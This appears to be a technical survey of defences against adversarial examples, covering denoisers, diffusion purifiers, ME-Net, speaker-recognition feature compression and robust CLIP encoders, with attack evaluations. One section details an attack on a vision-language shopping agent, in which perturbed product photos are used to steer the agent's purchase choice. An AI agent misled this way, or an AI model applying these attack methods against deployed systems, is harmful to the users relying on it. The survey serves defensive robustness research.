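HGD lowers the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy under PGD from 43.29% to 7.86% but hardly changes its clean accuracy, so testing on clean images would not reveal the problem. The denoisers were trained with a different classifier, but that doesn't explain the drop. The TRADES classifier alone keeps 44.10% accuracy even under AutoAttack, but under ordinary PGD it keeps only 34.94% behind APE-GAN, 24.28% behind NRP and 13.84% behind HGD. With HGD, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples that the simpler attack found. HGD also reduced accuracy under PGD with two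 other forms of adversarial training, from 43.56% to 9.09% with MMA and from 48.54% to 10.97% with MART.

A simple condition shows how a denoiser can undo a classifier's robustness. Suppose the classifier correctly labels every picture within ε of the original x. The defended system is then certain to be right if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every permitted } \delta$$

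Without a denoiser, g(x+δ) is x+δ, so the condition always holds. A denoiser that enlarges some changes can push the image out of the region where the classifier is reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that, under an end-to-end attack, the attacked images were on average 7.51 away from the originals before denoising and 18.68 after, so the denoiser made the perturbation about two and a half times as large. These distances add up the changes to all pixels, so they don't test the condition directly.

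### Training on attacks through the denoiser

Zhou and colleagues first attribute the problem to the training examples, which come from attacking a fixed classifier and so stay the same however the denoiser changes. Training on them therefore never targets the denoiser's own weaknesses. Cascade adversarial training had a similar problem with its saved images. To test this explanation, they retrained APE-GAN and HGD on PGD examples computed through the denoiser and classifier together, keeping each method's original loss. Both became clearly more robust, but the classifier still did better without either pre-processor.

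The remaining gap led to a second explanation. The original losses teach a denoiser to restore pictures, but not to resist an attacker who tries to steer its output. JATP therefore trains the denoiser as follows, with an adversarially trained classifier whose weights stay fixed:

1. Find the permitted change δ that most disturbs the activations of an inner layer of the whole system. Zhou and colleagues avoid attacking the label loss here because such an attack can leave clues about the correct label in the picture, which the denoiser could learn to exploit.
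2. Pass the attacked picture through the denoiser and classifier, and compute the loss.
3. Update only the denoiser's weights, then repeat with a new attack.

For each picture, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\mathrm{BCE}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{feat}}\,(1-p_y) + \beta\,\|g(x+\delta)-x\|_2$$

The first term is a cross-entropy loss with an added penalty on the most probable wrong class. The second, ℓ_feat, measures how far the attack shifts the classifier's inner activations, and it has a larger weight when p_y, the probability of the correct label on the clean picture, is low. The third keeps the output close to the original picture. α is 5 and β is 3.

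JATP avoided most of the accuracy loss that other denoisers caused. With the TRADES classifier, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.25%, more than twice that of any other denoiser but slightly below the 44.10% of the classifier alone. Zhou and colleagues also moved the trained denoiser to the PGD, MMA and MART classifiers and ran three attacks on each. The denoiser lowered accuracy under attack in all nine tests, by 0.5 to 2.7 points, but raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points. In a variant, they trained the classifier and denoiser together before moving the denoiser, which improved four of the nine results by at most 0.8 points.

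Joint training may have succeeded mainly by making the denoiser harmless. A pre-processor that returned every picture unchanged would give exactly the same accuracy as the classifier alone. Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022) report results that support this interpretation in *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*. They re-implemented joint training with a U-net in front of a ResNet-18, training both from scratch. The system kept 47.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 alone. When they put the same U-net in front of an ordinary ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 94.2% and robust accuracy was 0.4%, nearly the same as with no defence, so almost all the robustness of the jointly trained system had been in its classifier.

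### A robust pre-processor for ordinary classifiers

Cann and colleagues wanted the pre-processor to provide the robustness, so that one training run could protect several existing classifiers. They froze an ordinary classifier, which they call the guide model, and ran PGD through the pre-processor and guide together. The pre-processor then learned to make the guide's class scores on the attacked picture match its scores on the clean one:

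$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{Huber}\big(f(g_\phi(x+\delta)),\, f(x)\big)\right]$$

Here φ stands for the pre-processor's weights, and δ is the change that PGD finds by raising the cross-entropy loss. The Huber loss grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones, so a few extreme scores don't dominate training. In effect, this is adversarial training of the whole pipeline with its second half frozen. Cann and colleagues call the resulting pre-processor a robust transferable feature extractor (RTFE).

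They compared it with adversarial training and joint training under 20 steps of end-to-end PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.1 | 67.2 | 49.1 | 55.2 | 24.2 |
| Joint training | 83.9 | 66.3 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
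| RTFE | 75.9 | 62.8 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 17.7 |

The RTFE result is the best evidence that much of the weakness of earlier denoisers came from their training. The RTFE is a U-net based on HGD's. With an ordinary classifier behind it, the RTFE kept 49.9% accuracy at 8/255, while HGD kept 0.01% in Kang and colleagues' comparison. The experiments differ in other details, but these could hardly account for a gap of 50 points.

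The RTFE is still not a better defence than adversarial training. It leads by 0.8 points only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where its clean accuracy is 8 points lower. Cann and colleagues attribute the lead to the U-net's additional capacity, since the adversarially trained system was a ResNet-18 alone. An attack with 100 steps and five restarts lowered the RTFE's accuracy only marginally. But the evaluation relied on PGD, and AutoAttack often lowers a network's accuracy by several more points, which could easily reverse such a small lead.

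Reusing an RTFE also reduces accuracy. A ResNet-18 placed behind an RTFE trained with another ResNet-18 had 58.9% clean accuracy and 37.7% robust accuracy, even though the two networks differed only in their random initial weights. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, had 44.5% and 27.4%. An RTFE trained on CIFAR-100 and moved to CIFAR-10 still had 88.4% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was only 5.8%.

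Cann and colleagues argue that these losses occur because some adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data that every network learns, while others exploit faults peculiar to one network. An RTFE trained with a single guide adapts to both, so part of what it learns is useless for other networks. They therefore trained RTFEs with up to six guide models at once and tested them on VGG16, an architecture not among the guides. Clean accuracy rose steadily with each additional guide, but robust accuracy stopped improving after about three.

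### A diffusion model fine-tuned on adversarial noise

Diffusion purifiers can also learn from attacks. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, start from the observation that DiffPure's network expects a clean picture with noise added, whereas in use it receives an attacked picture with noise added. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) fine-tunes the network to remove the perturbation along with the noise. During training, the network's input at time t is

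$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + \frac{\alpha_T(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_T)}\,\epsilon_a$$

where x_0 is the clean picture, ε is Gaussian noise, ε_a is the adversarial perturbation and T is the time at which purification begins. At time T, the last coefficient equals √α_T, so the perturbation is as strong as in DiffPure's noisy picture. At time 0 it is zero. The network therefore learns to remove the perturbation gradually on the way back.

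Li and colleagues find ε_a by running three PGD steps through the diffusion network and a frozen, ordinary classifier. The training attack uses the network's one-step estimate of the clean image rather than the full purification, and holds t and ε fixed to avoid needing EOT. Fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

They tested the resulting defence with 200 steps of PGD, 20 EOT samples per step and the exact gradient of the full purifier, computed with checkpointing. The adversarially trained network in the next table was tested with AutoAttack instead. All three systems use a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, and the figures are percentages. The ℓ1 bound limits the sum of the absolute changes to an image's pixel values.

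| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on synthetic pictures | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

ADBM is 5.5 points more accurate than DiffPure under the ℓ∞ attack. Most of that gain depends on how Li and colleagues generate the training attack. When they left the classifier out of that attack, or let t or ε vary during it, accuracy was only 43.7% to 44.3%. This supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation for denoisers. ADBM still trails adversarial training by 23 points.

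Under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, ADBM leads by 41 and 34 points. Neither defence was trained on these attacks, so the result shows a real advantage against unexpected kinds of perturbation. Most of that advantage comes from diffusion purification itself, since DiffPure has nearly as large a lead. A network trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks would be harder to beat. Li and colleagues also tested black-box attacks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where ADBM averaged 93.21% and the best adversarially trained network 81.38%. But gradient-free attacks had also failed to reveal most of DiffPure's weaknesses.

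Li and colleagues also show theoretically that if the purifier takes a single step without adding fresh noise, the expected squared distance between the purified and clean pictures is at most (1 − α_T)T/α_T times the training loss. The corresponding bound for DiffPure always includes the full size of the perturbation. However, the theorem assumes that the loss is low for the attacked picture, and an end-to-end attacker is likely to find pictures for which it is high.

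ADBM transfers between classifiers better than the RTFE. After fine-tuning with a WRN-70-16, it protected a WRN-28-10 and a vision transformer about as well as versions fine-tuned for those networks. This may be because a diffusion model produces natural-looking pictures, which any classifier can handle, whereas the RTFE is trained only to produce the right scores in its guide model.

### ME-Net and its lost advantage

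Unlike JATP, ME-Net (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) appeared to improve substantially on adversarial training. It treats a picture as a matrix of colour values. Natural pictures have a simple large-scale structure. For most CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than five singular values, which measure the strength of a matrix's separate patterns, hold 90% of the total energy. ME-Net sets random pixels to zero, then uses matrix estimation to fill them in with values that fit this structure. Yang and colleagues expected the deletion to destroy the adversarial pattern and the reconstruction to recover the object.

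The defence was tested with three reconstruction algorithms. The simplest, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), discards the small singular values. The slowest finds the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values that roughly matches the remaining pixels. The classifier trains on the reconstructed images, and in the stronger version of the defence it trains on seven-step PGD attacks.

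ME-Net's reconstruction step is not differentiable, so Yang and colleagues attacked it with 1,000 steps of BPDA. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarially trained ME-Net kept 52.8% accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. With a wider network, the scores were 55.1% and 46.8%. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 85.5% compared with 79.4%. Two attacks they designed specifically for ME-Net left accuracy at 62.5% and 74.7%. Both were weaker than ordinary BPDA, so they added no evidence of robustness.

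Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated ME-Net in 2020 with BPDA and EOT together, and the accuracy of the adversarially trained USVT version fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40%, so adding ME-Net lowered accuracy by at least eight points, rather than raising it by about eight as it had appeared to. Croce and Hein reported a still lower 26.3% for adversarially trained ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the slowest reconstruction method with adversarial training, but it is unlikely to be much stronger, since Yang and colleagues found that the three methods differed by less than a point under BPDA.

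Yang and colleagues ran their attack for a thousand steps without EOT, but this may not have averaged out the random masks. Each step could change a colour value by a quarter of the budget, so the last few masks may have had too much influence on the final image. Gao and colleagues later found that taking many steps without EOT did average out the randomness in other defences.

The same mistake recurred with Sabre, a later pre-processor that resembles ME-Net. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the Sabre paper compared Sabre with ME-Net without mentioning that researchers had broken ME-Net, and did not test Sabre against a similar attack. Sabre obscured its gradients much as ME-Net had, and correcting one line of code was enough to break it. The Sabre paper's comparison with adversarial training was also unreliable because its implementation of adversarial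 training was incorrect.

### A reported gain in speaker recognition

The most favourable result for a combined defence comes from audio rather than images. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, studied systems that identify who is speaking. These systems first convert the recording into a table of acoustic features, with one row for each frame, a short stretch of sound. A defender can therefore intervene at two points, the waveform and the feature table.

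Chen and colleagues tested 22 transformations. Fourteen alter the waveform, for example by adding noise or compressing the file. The other eight are versions of their own method, feature compression (FeCo), which shortens the feature table. FeCo uses k-means clustering to sort N frames into about rN groups of similar frames, where r is a chosen ratio between 0 and 1, then replaces each group with its average. The result varies between runs because k-means starts from randomly chosen frames.

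The attackers knew every detail of the defence. They used BPDA, EOT and additional techniques for the feature table. Most transformations failed under these attacks when used alone, although BPDA could not break some of the audio compression formats. FeCo was weak by itself even against attackers who ignored it. A recogniser without adversarial training kept only 13% to 21% accuracy under PGD with the best version of FeCo in front of it.

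Combining FeCo with adversarial training increased accuracy under full white-box attack by 13.62% over adversarial training alone. The attacker also needed about a hundred times as much computation and had to distort the recording more. The other transformations did not reliably improve on adversarial training, which is closer to the results for images.

FeCo's gain is larger than the one ME-Net lost, and Chen and colleagues already included EOT, the technique that revealed ME-Net's weakness. Their evidence is therefore stronger than what ME-Net originally had, but it still comes from the team that designed the defence. They call FeCo differentiable because standard software can backpropagate through it, and acknowledge that this usage is not rigorous. In ordinary k-means, the gradient passes through the group averages but not through the assignment of frames to groups, which changes in jumps.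 An attack that follows this gradient may miss adversarial examples that work by moving frames between groups. An attacker could check for these using BPDA with a soft version of k-means, in which each frame belongs partly to several groups.

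## Purifiers and robust encoders in vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and text as input, and can describe the picture, answer questions about it or, as part of an agent, act on what it shows. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, which a language model processes along with the text. A defender can train the image encoder on attacked pictures or place a purifier in front of it.

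### A shopping agent behind a purifier

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on two tasks, placing them in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model whose weights are public. In TextVQA, the agent answers questions about photographs that contain text. In the web shop task, it sees a page with five products and has to choose the one named in the search box. The attacker controls the photo of a wrong product and tries to make the agent choose that product.

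The perturbation budget was 8/255 on TextVQA and 64/255 on the shop pages. A change of 64/255 is easy to see, but two annotators recognised the altered products at least as accurately as the clean ones, so the right choice was still clear.

The main attacker was grey-box, which is realistic for a web shop, where a seller can upload a photo and download the model but may know nothing about the purifier. Each shop photo had eight attacked versions, three of them "web-hardened" to survive the compression, resizing, noise and blur that a website might apply. The accuracy figures use the most damaging version for each page.

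The best purifier was based on Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a diffusion purifier that adds more noise where the model's attention is highest. Lin and colleagues shortened DC from 200 runs of the diffusion network to four. This version, DC-4, was about as accurate as the original on the shop pages and took one second per purified copy instead of 46.

The purifier's effect on clean accuracy depended mainly on picture size. The diffusion model works on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, and shrinking the TextVQA photographs to that size lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0) because small text was lost. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution, with a majority vote over 20 purified copies, lowered it by only 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6). Averaging the scores of four copies instead lowered it by 10.8 points. On the shop pages, where the agent relies more on product photos than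 on fine print, the drop with DC-4 was 3.0 points.

Against the web-hardened perturbations, DC-4 kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 shop pages (76.7 to 92.5). The team compared it with JPEG compression, colour reduction and added noise, each set to reduce clean accuracy no more than DC-4 did. None kept accuracy above 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7). Without any defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 37 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 38%, and the three transformations had hardly helped. The gap was similar on 273 new pages against all eight versions, with 83.2% accuracy for DC-4 and at most 44.0% for the others.

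A grey-box attacker can also guess the compression level of a JPEG defence. On TextVQA, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept 70.6% accuracy against perturbations prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 58.5%, so part of the original score came from the attacker guessing the wrong compression level.

The protection on the shop pages came from the overall amount of noise. Removing DC-4's attention mask changed its grey-box accuracy by 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error. SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each picture needs, kept 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly rose when the attack made smooth changes, because these look like ordinary picture content.

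### When the attacker knows the purifier

Lin and colleagues also ran an end-to-end attack on the shop pages, using exact gradients through every run of the diffusion network and BPDA only for JPEG. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% intervals. DiffCAP, the last purifier in the table, comes from *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, by Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025). It adds noise to a picture until the picture's embedding stops changing much, and then denoises it. Lin and colleagues attacked SSNI and DiffCAP on 20 pages and the other defences on 60.

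| Defence | End-to-end attack | Grey-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) | 87.5 (79.2–94.2) |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the mask | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) | 89.2 (81.7–95.8) |
| Diffusion with a fixed noise level | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) | 85.0 (75.0–93.3) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) |
| Added Gaussian noise | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) | 39.6 (28.3–51.3) |
| SSNI | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) | 45.0 (25.0–65.0) |
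| DiffCAP | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) | 25.0 (10.0–45.0) |

The grey-box column covers all eight attacked versions. DC-4 scores slightly higher in this column than against the three web-hardened versions alone. The difference is presumably due to chance, since DC-4 draws fresh noise each time.

DC-4 lost 30 points when the attacker knew about it, and the fixed noise level lost 34. DC-4 still did better against an informed attacker than JPEG did against an uninformed one.

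The end-to-end scores may still be too high. As a check, the team ran the attack three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart. The fixed-level purifier lost another 15 points (2.5 to 30.0), so the original attack had stopped too early. DC-4 fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but 97.5% is so far above the 57.5% in the table that the check must have used easier pages or fewer kinds of perturbation.

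The team also varied the budget on ten pages. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and still 30% at 128/255. Accuracy that does not fall when the budget triples is one of the warning signs of masked gradients. But ten pages is a very small sample, and the attacker could not alter the photo of the right product, which limits the attack even at a huge budget. The version with more noise has the highest score in the table, but the team ran neither check on it.

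### What a secret purifier is worth

An attacker who suspects that a model uses a purifier, but doesn't know which, can craft the attack against a public one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They placed eight purifiers, one at a time, in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, and attacked using PGD with EOT through a ninth purifier, a diffusion process with three denoising steps. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the purifier under test, not even through queries.

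At 4/255, these attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across the eight purifiers and the classifier with no purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone was 79.5%. The table shows the percentage of 500 pictures that each system got wrong.

| Purifier under test | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the public purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
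| Noise and Gaussian filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

With DiffPure in place, attacking the classifier alone caused barely more errors than no attack, while attacking through the public purifier caused errors on almost two thirds of the images. Keeping a purifier secret therefore helps mainly against attackers who do not expect one. Switching randomly between several purifiers would probably add little, because the same attacked image often works against most of them.

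The attacker does need a suitable stand-in. With the mean filter as the stand-in, only 7.4% of attacks on DiffPure succeeded. The gradient also matters. Identity BPDA, which generally fails on diffusion purifiers, succeeded only 15.8% of the time against DiffPure through the same public purifier.

The experiment also favoured the attacker in some ways, because the classifier was known and the public purifier was a diffusion model, like five of the eight targets. Purifiers for ImageNet-sized pictures often share a model too. Fu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, for example, both used one that Dhariwal and Nichol had released in 2021. A defender who trained a new generator and kept the classifier private might do better. For the shopping agent, an attacker who practised on a public purifier would probably leave DC-4 with an accuracy between its grey-box and end-to-end scores.

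Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. At 4/255, attacks computed on one classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. Attacks that used the target's own gradients succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time. Even the highest of these rates is below the lowest attack success rate against a purifier, 58.0%, where the attacker had no access to the purifier. The attacks on the trained classifiers ran for ten steps instead of 40. Longer attacks would raise these rates, but they would have to raise them a great deal to close the gap.

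The robust classifiers share some weaknesses. Adversarial images made to fool a robust Swin-B also fooled a robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time, about a third as often as a direct attack. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the average transfer rate rose to 37.2%.

### How TeCoA and FARE train the image encoder

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP also has a text encoder, and training brings the two encoders' embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. CLIP can therefore classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification.

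TeCoA and FARE both start from CLIP's image encoder and continue its training on PGD examples from ImageNet. They differ in what the attack tries to spoil and the encoder learns to preserve, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) explains. TeCoA uses the class labels. Write v for the encoder in training and t_j for the text embedding of class j, which stays fixed. For a picture x with label y, TeCoA minimises

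$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{\exp\left(t_y^{\top} v(x+\delta)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(t_j^{\top} v(x+\delta)\right)}$$

This is ordinary adversarial training, with the text embeddings in place of a classifier's last layer. FARE needs no labels. It keeps a copy v₀ of the original encoder and minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \|v(x+\delta) - v_0(x)\|_2^2$$

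The new encoder should give the attacked picture the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. A language model that already works with CLIP can then use the new encoder without retraining and with little loss in performance on clean pictures. Sim-CLIP is a similar method that compares the embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions.

The strength of the training attack matters here too. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA originally used two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. TeCoA later performed better with ten steps in the FARE experiments.

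In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested both encoders with 100-step versions of AutoAttack's APGD attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for encoders trained at 4/255. The last three columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
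| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on, but loses 19 points of clean accuracy on other datasets, compared with 12 for FARE. Both are well below the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, which keep almost 60% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget.

Their protection also drops quickly beyond the training budget. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 had 70.6% accuracy on clean images, 44.6% under attack at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255.

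Larger-scale adversarial training seems to help. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several encoders inside a multimodal model. On one benchmark under attack at 4/255, the model scored 40.94 with FARE and 57.82 with the best encoder from large-scale adversarial training, which also had the higher clean score. The attack was fairly weak, since the model still scored 28.4 with the original CLIP encoder.

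Robust encoders share weaknesses, as the trained classifiers do. Wang and colleagues put FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Direct attacks at 4/255 succeeded on 12.8% to 13.8% of the questions. Attacks computed on one robust encoder succeeded on another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while attacks computed on the original CLIP encoder almost never succeeded on the robust ones. Transfer was strongest between FARE and Sim-CLIP, which have nearly the same training objective. Attacks computed on FARE succeeded on Sim-CLIP 11.6% of the time, almost as often as attacks computed on Sim-CLIP itself. The success rates are low partly because the attack was weak, fooling even the undefended model on only 35.0% of the questions.

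### Purifiers and encoders under different attacks

Fu and colleagues compared both kinds of defence in the same LLaVA model and found that purifiers did much better. But the attack was grey-box for the purifiers and white-box for the robust encoders, which are part of the model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the VQAv2 question set.

| Defence | The attack used gradients of | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
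|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole system | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | The whole system | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE | The whole system | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| DiffPure | The model without the purifier | 67.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| DiffCAP | The model without the purifier | 70.3 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

Fu and colleagues separately tested DiffCAP against an attacker who knew about it, but they did not include the robust encoders. At 8/255, the model kept 66.9% accuracy on VQAv2 under identity BPDA with EOT, compared with 67.5% under an attack that ignored the purifier. The difference is small, as one would expect, because identity BPDA does not use the purifier's true gradient. Lin and colleagues used exact gradients and reduced DiffCAP's score on the shop pages from 25.0% to 10.0%, though with a much larger budget.

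Zhang and colleagues had meant to give both defences the same end-to-end attack. Their defence, CLIPure, adjusts CLIP's embedding of the image rather than the pixels. One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the embedding towards that of the unfinished caption "a photo of a", and the other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model of embeddings. They reported 72.6% accuracy for CLIPure-Cos on ImageNet at 4/255, far above TeCoA, FARE and every adversarially trained classifier.

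An appendix to the CLIPure paper now withdraws its white-box results. Each CLIPure step follows a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which the test code had not computed. MimicDiffusion's original evaluation had the same flaw. Under Square Attack at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos had 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under BPDA, CLIPure-Diff had 0.1%.

The appendix also explains why CLIPure-Cos had not harmed clean accuracy. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the embedding, and the steps were very large, so the embedding swung back and forth. After an even number of steps, the defence returned an embedding that pointed in almost the same direction as the one it had received.

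Zhang and colleagues claim that CLIPure-Diff still works against black-box attacks. It kept about 60% accuracy under Square Attack at 8/255, averaged over 13 datasets, while TeCoA and FARE kept less than 5%. However, TeCoA and FARE both have a clean accuracy of 73.45% in that test, almost the same as the original CLIP, although they scored 54.2% and 61.1% earlier. Zhang and colleagues probably loaded the original encoder by mistake, so the test does not show how TeCoA and FARE would perform under Square Attack.

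Other test-time defences have had similar trouble or have not faced a serious attack. *ATAC* (2025) reports that two such defences for CLIP, including its own, lost most of their robustness under attacks designed for them at 4/255. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend, a purifier for multimodal models. It describes such attacks on the related text purifiers as straightforward but untried.

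No study appears to have tested a purifier and an adversarially trained encoder in the same vision-language model under the same working end-to-end attack. Lin and colleagues included no robust encoder, and Wang and colleagues tested the two families on different tasks. The corrected CLIPure results come closest. FARE kept 8.5% accuracy and TeCoA 10.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, twice their training budget. CLIPure-Diff kept 0.1%, though that figure may come from other datasets. All three scores are too low for their order to matter much. At their training budget of 4/255, both encoders keep about a third of their answers correct under direct attack, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a diffusion purifier in front of the same model.

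## Why adversarial training holds up better

Later attacks lowered the reported robustness of plain adversarial training by a few points and that of most purifiers by tens of points. Most purifiers also ended up less robust than adversarially trained networks. These two findings may have different causes, since a defence's score can be stable simply because the defence was easy to test. The table lists five explanations, with the best support for each.

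| Explanation | Best support | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training practises against nearly the same attack it later faces | Proofs for simple networks; experiments with retrained purifiers | That PGD training reliably lowers the worst-case loss of a deep network |
| A purifier and its classifier form one larger network with its own adversarial examples | Proved in small examples; attacks on real systems | That every purifier trained without end-to-end attacks is vulnerable |
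| End-to-end gradients steer a diffusion purifier towards misclassified outputs | Proved for smooth purifiers | That steering succeeds on most pictures |
| Much of a diffusion purifier's robustness comes from its randomness | Experiments with known or fixed noise | How much a better attack could gain without knowing the noise |
| Adversarially trained networks are easier to test | Experiments with better gradients | How much further the scores of purifiers will fall |

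### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the maximum loss an attacker could later cause, and trains the model to minimise it. Most purifiers are not trained this way. DiffPure's diffusion model trains on clean images, and HGD trains on a fixed set of adversarial images.

Mądry and colleagues note that if a network's loss on a picture stays low under every permitted change, no permitted attack can make the network misclassify it. A cross-entropy below ln 2, or about 0.69, suffices, because the correct label then always has more than half the probability. A purifier that has only learned to reproduce clean pictures has no such guarantee. But even the best CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about a quarter of attacked pictures, so they are far from meeting this condition on every picture.

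The proof that training moves a network towards this condition assumes that the attack finds the true maximum of the loss, but PGD only approximates it, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes. A deeper gap is that the proof can fail even when the attack does find the true maximum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' use of Danskin's theorem, in which the training step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

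This can happen when several changes to a picture are equally damaging. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, making a network less sensitive to one of them may make it more sensitive to another. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and two changes to a picture produce the losses

$$L_1 = 2u + v, \qquad L_2 = -2u + v$$

At u = 0 the two losses are equal, so PGD may return either change. If it returns the first, training moves the weights by −η(2, 1), where η is the learning rate. This step lowers L₁ by 5η but raises L₂ by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises. The average of the two gradients is (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues' method searches for such combinations of gradients. When only one change gives the highest loss, the original argument works, as *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training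 on Separable Data* (2019) notes.

On CIFAR-10, the corrected method raised robustness faster early in training, but PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU activations with batch normalisation, both very common. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this.

Another gap is that the change with the highest cross-entropy loss need not cause a mistake, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. With ten classes, for example, one change to an image might give the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. A second change might give the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The first has a loss of 2.21 and the second only 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first, although only the second fools the classifier.

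Robey and colleagues conclude that using cross-entropy removes all guarantees. That seems too strong, because the guarantee for losses below ln 2 still holds. They propose that the attacker maximise how far a wrong class's score exceeds the correct one's, while training continues to minimise cross-entropy. The resulting networks were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on test pictures declines late in training while robustness on training pictures keeps rising. The flaw therefore seems to reduce the robustness of standard adversarial training only slightly.

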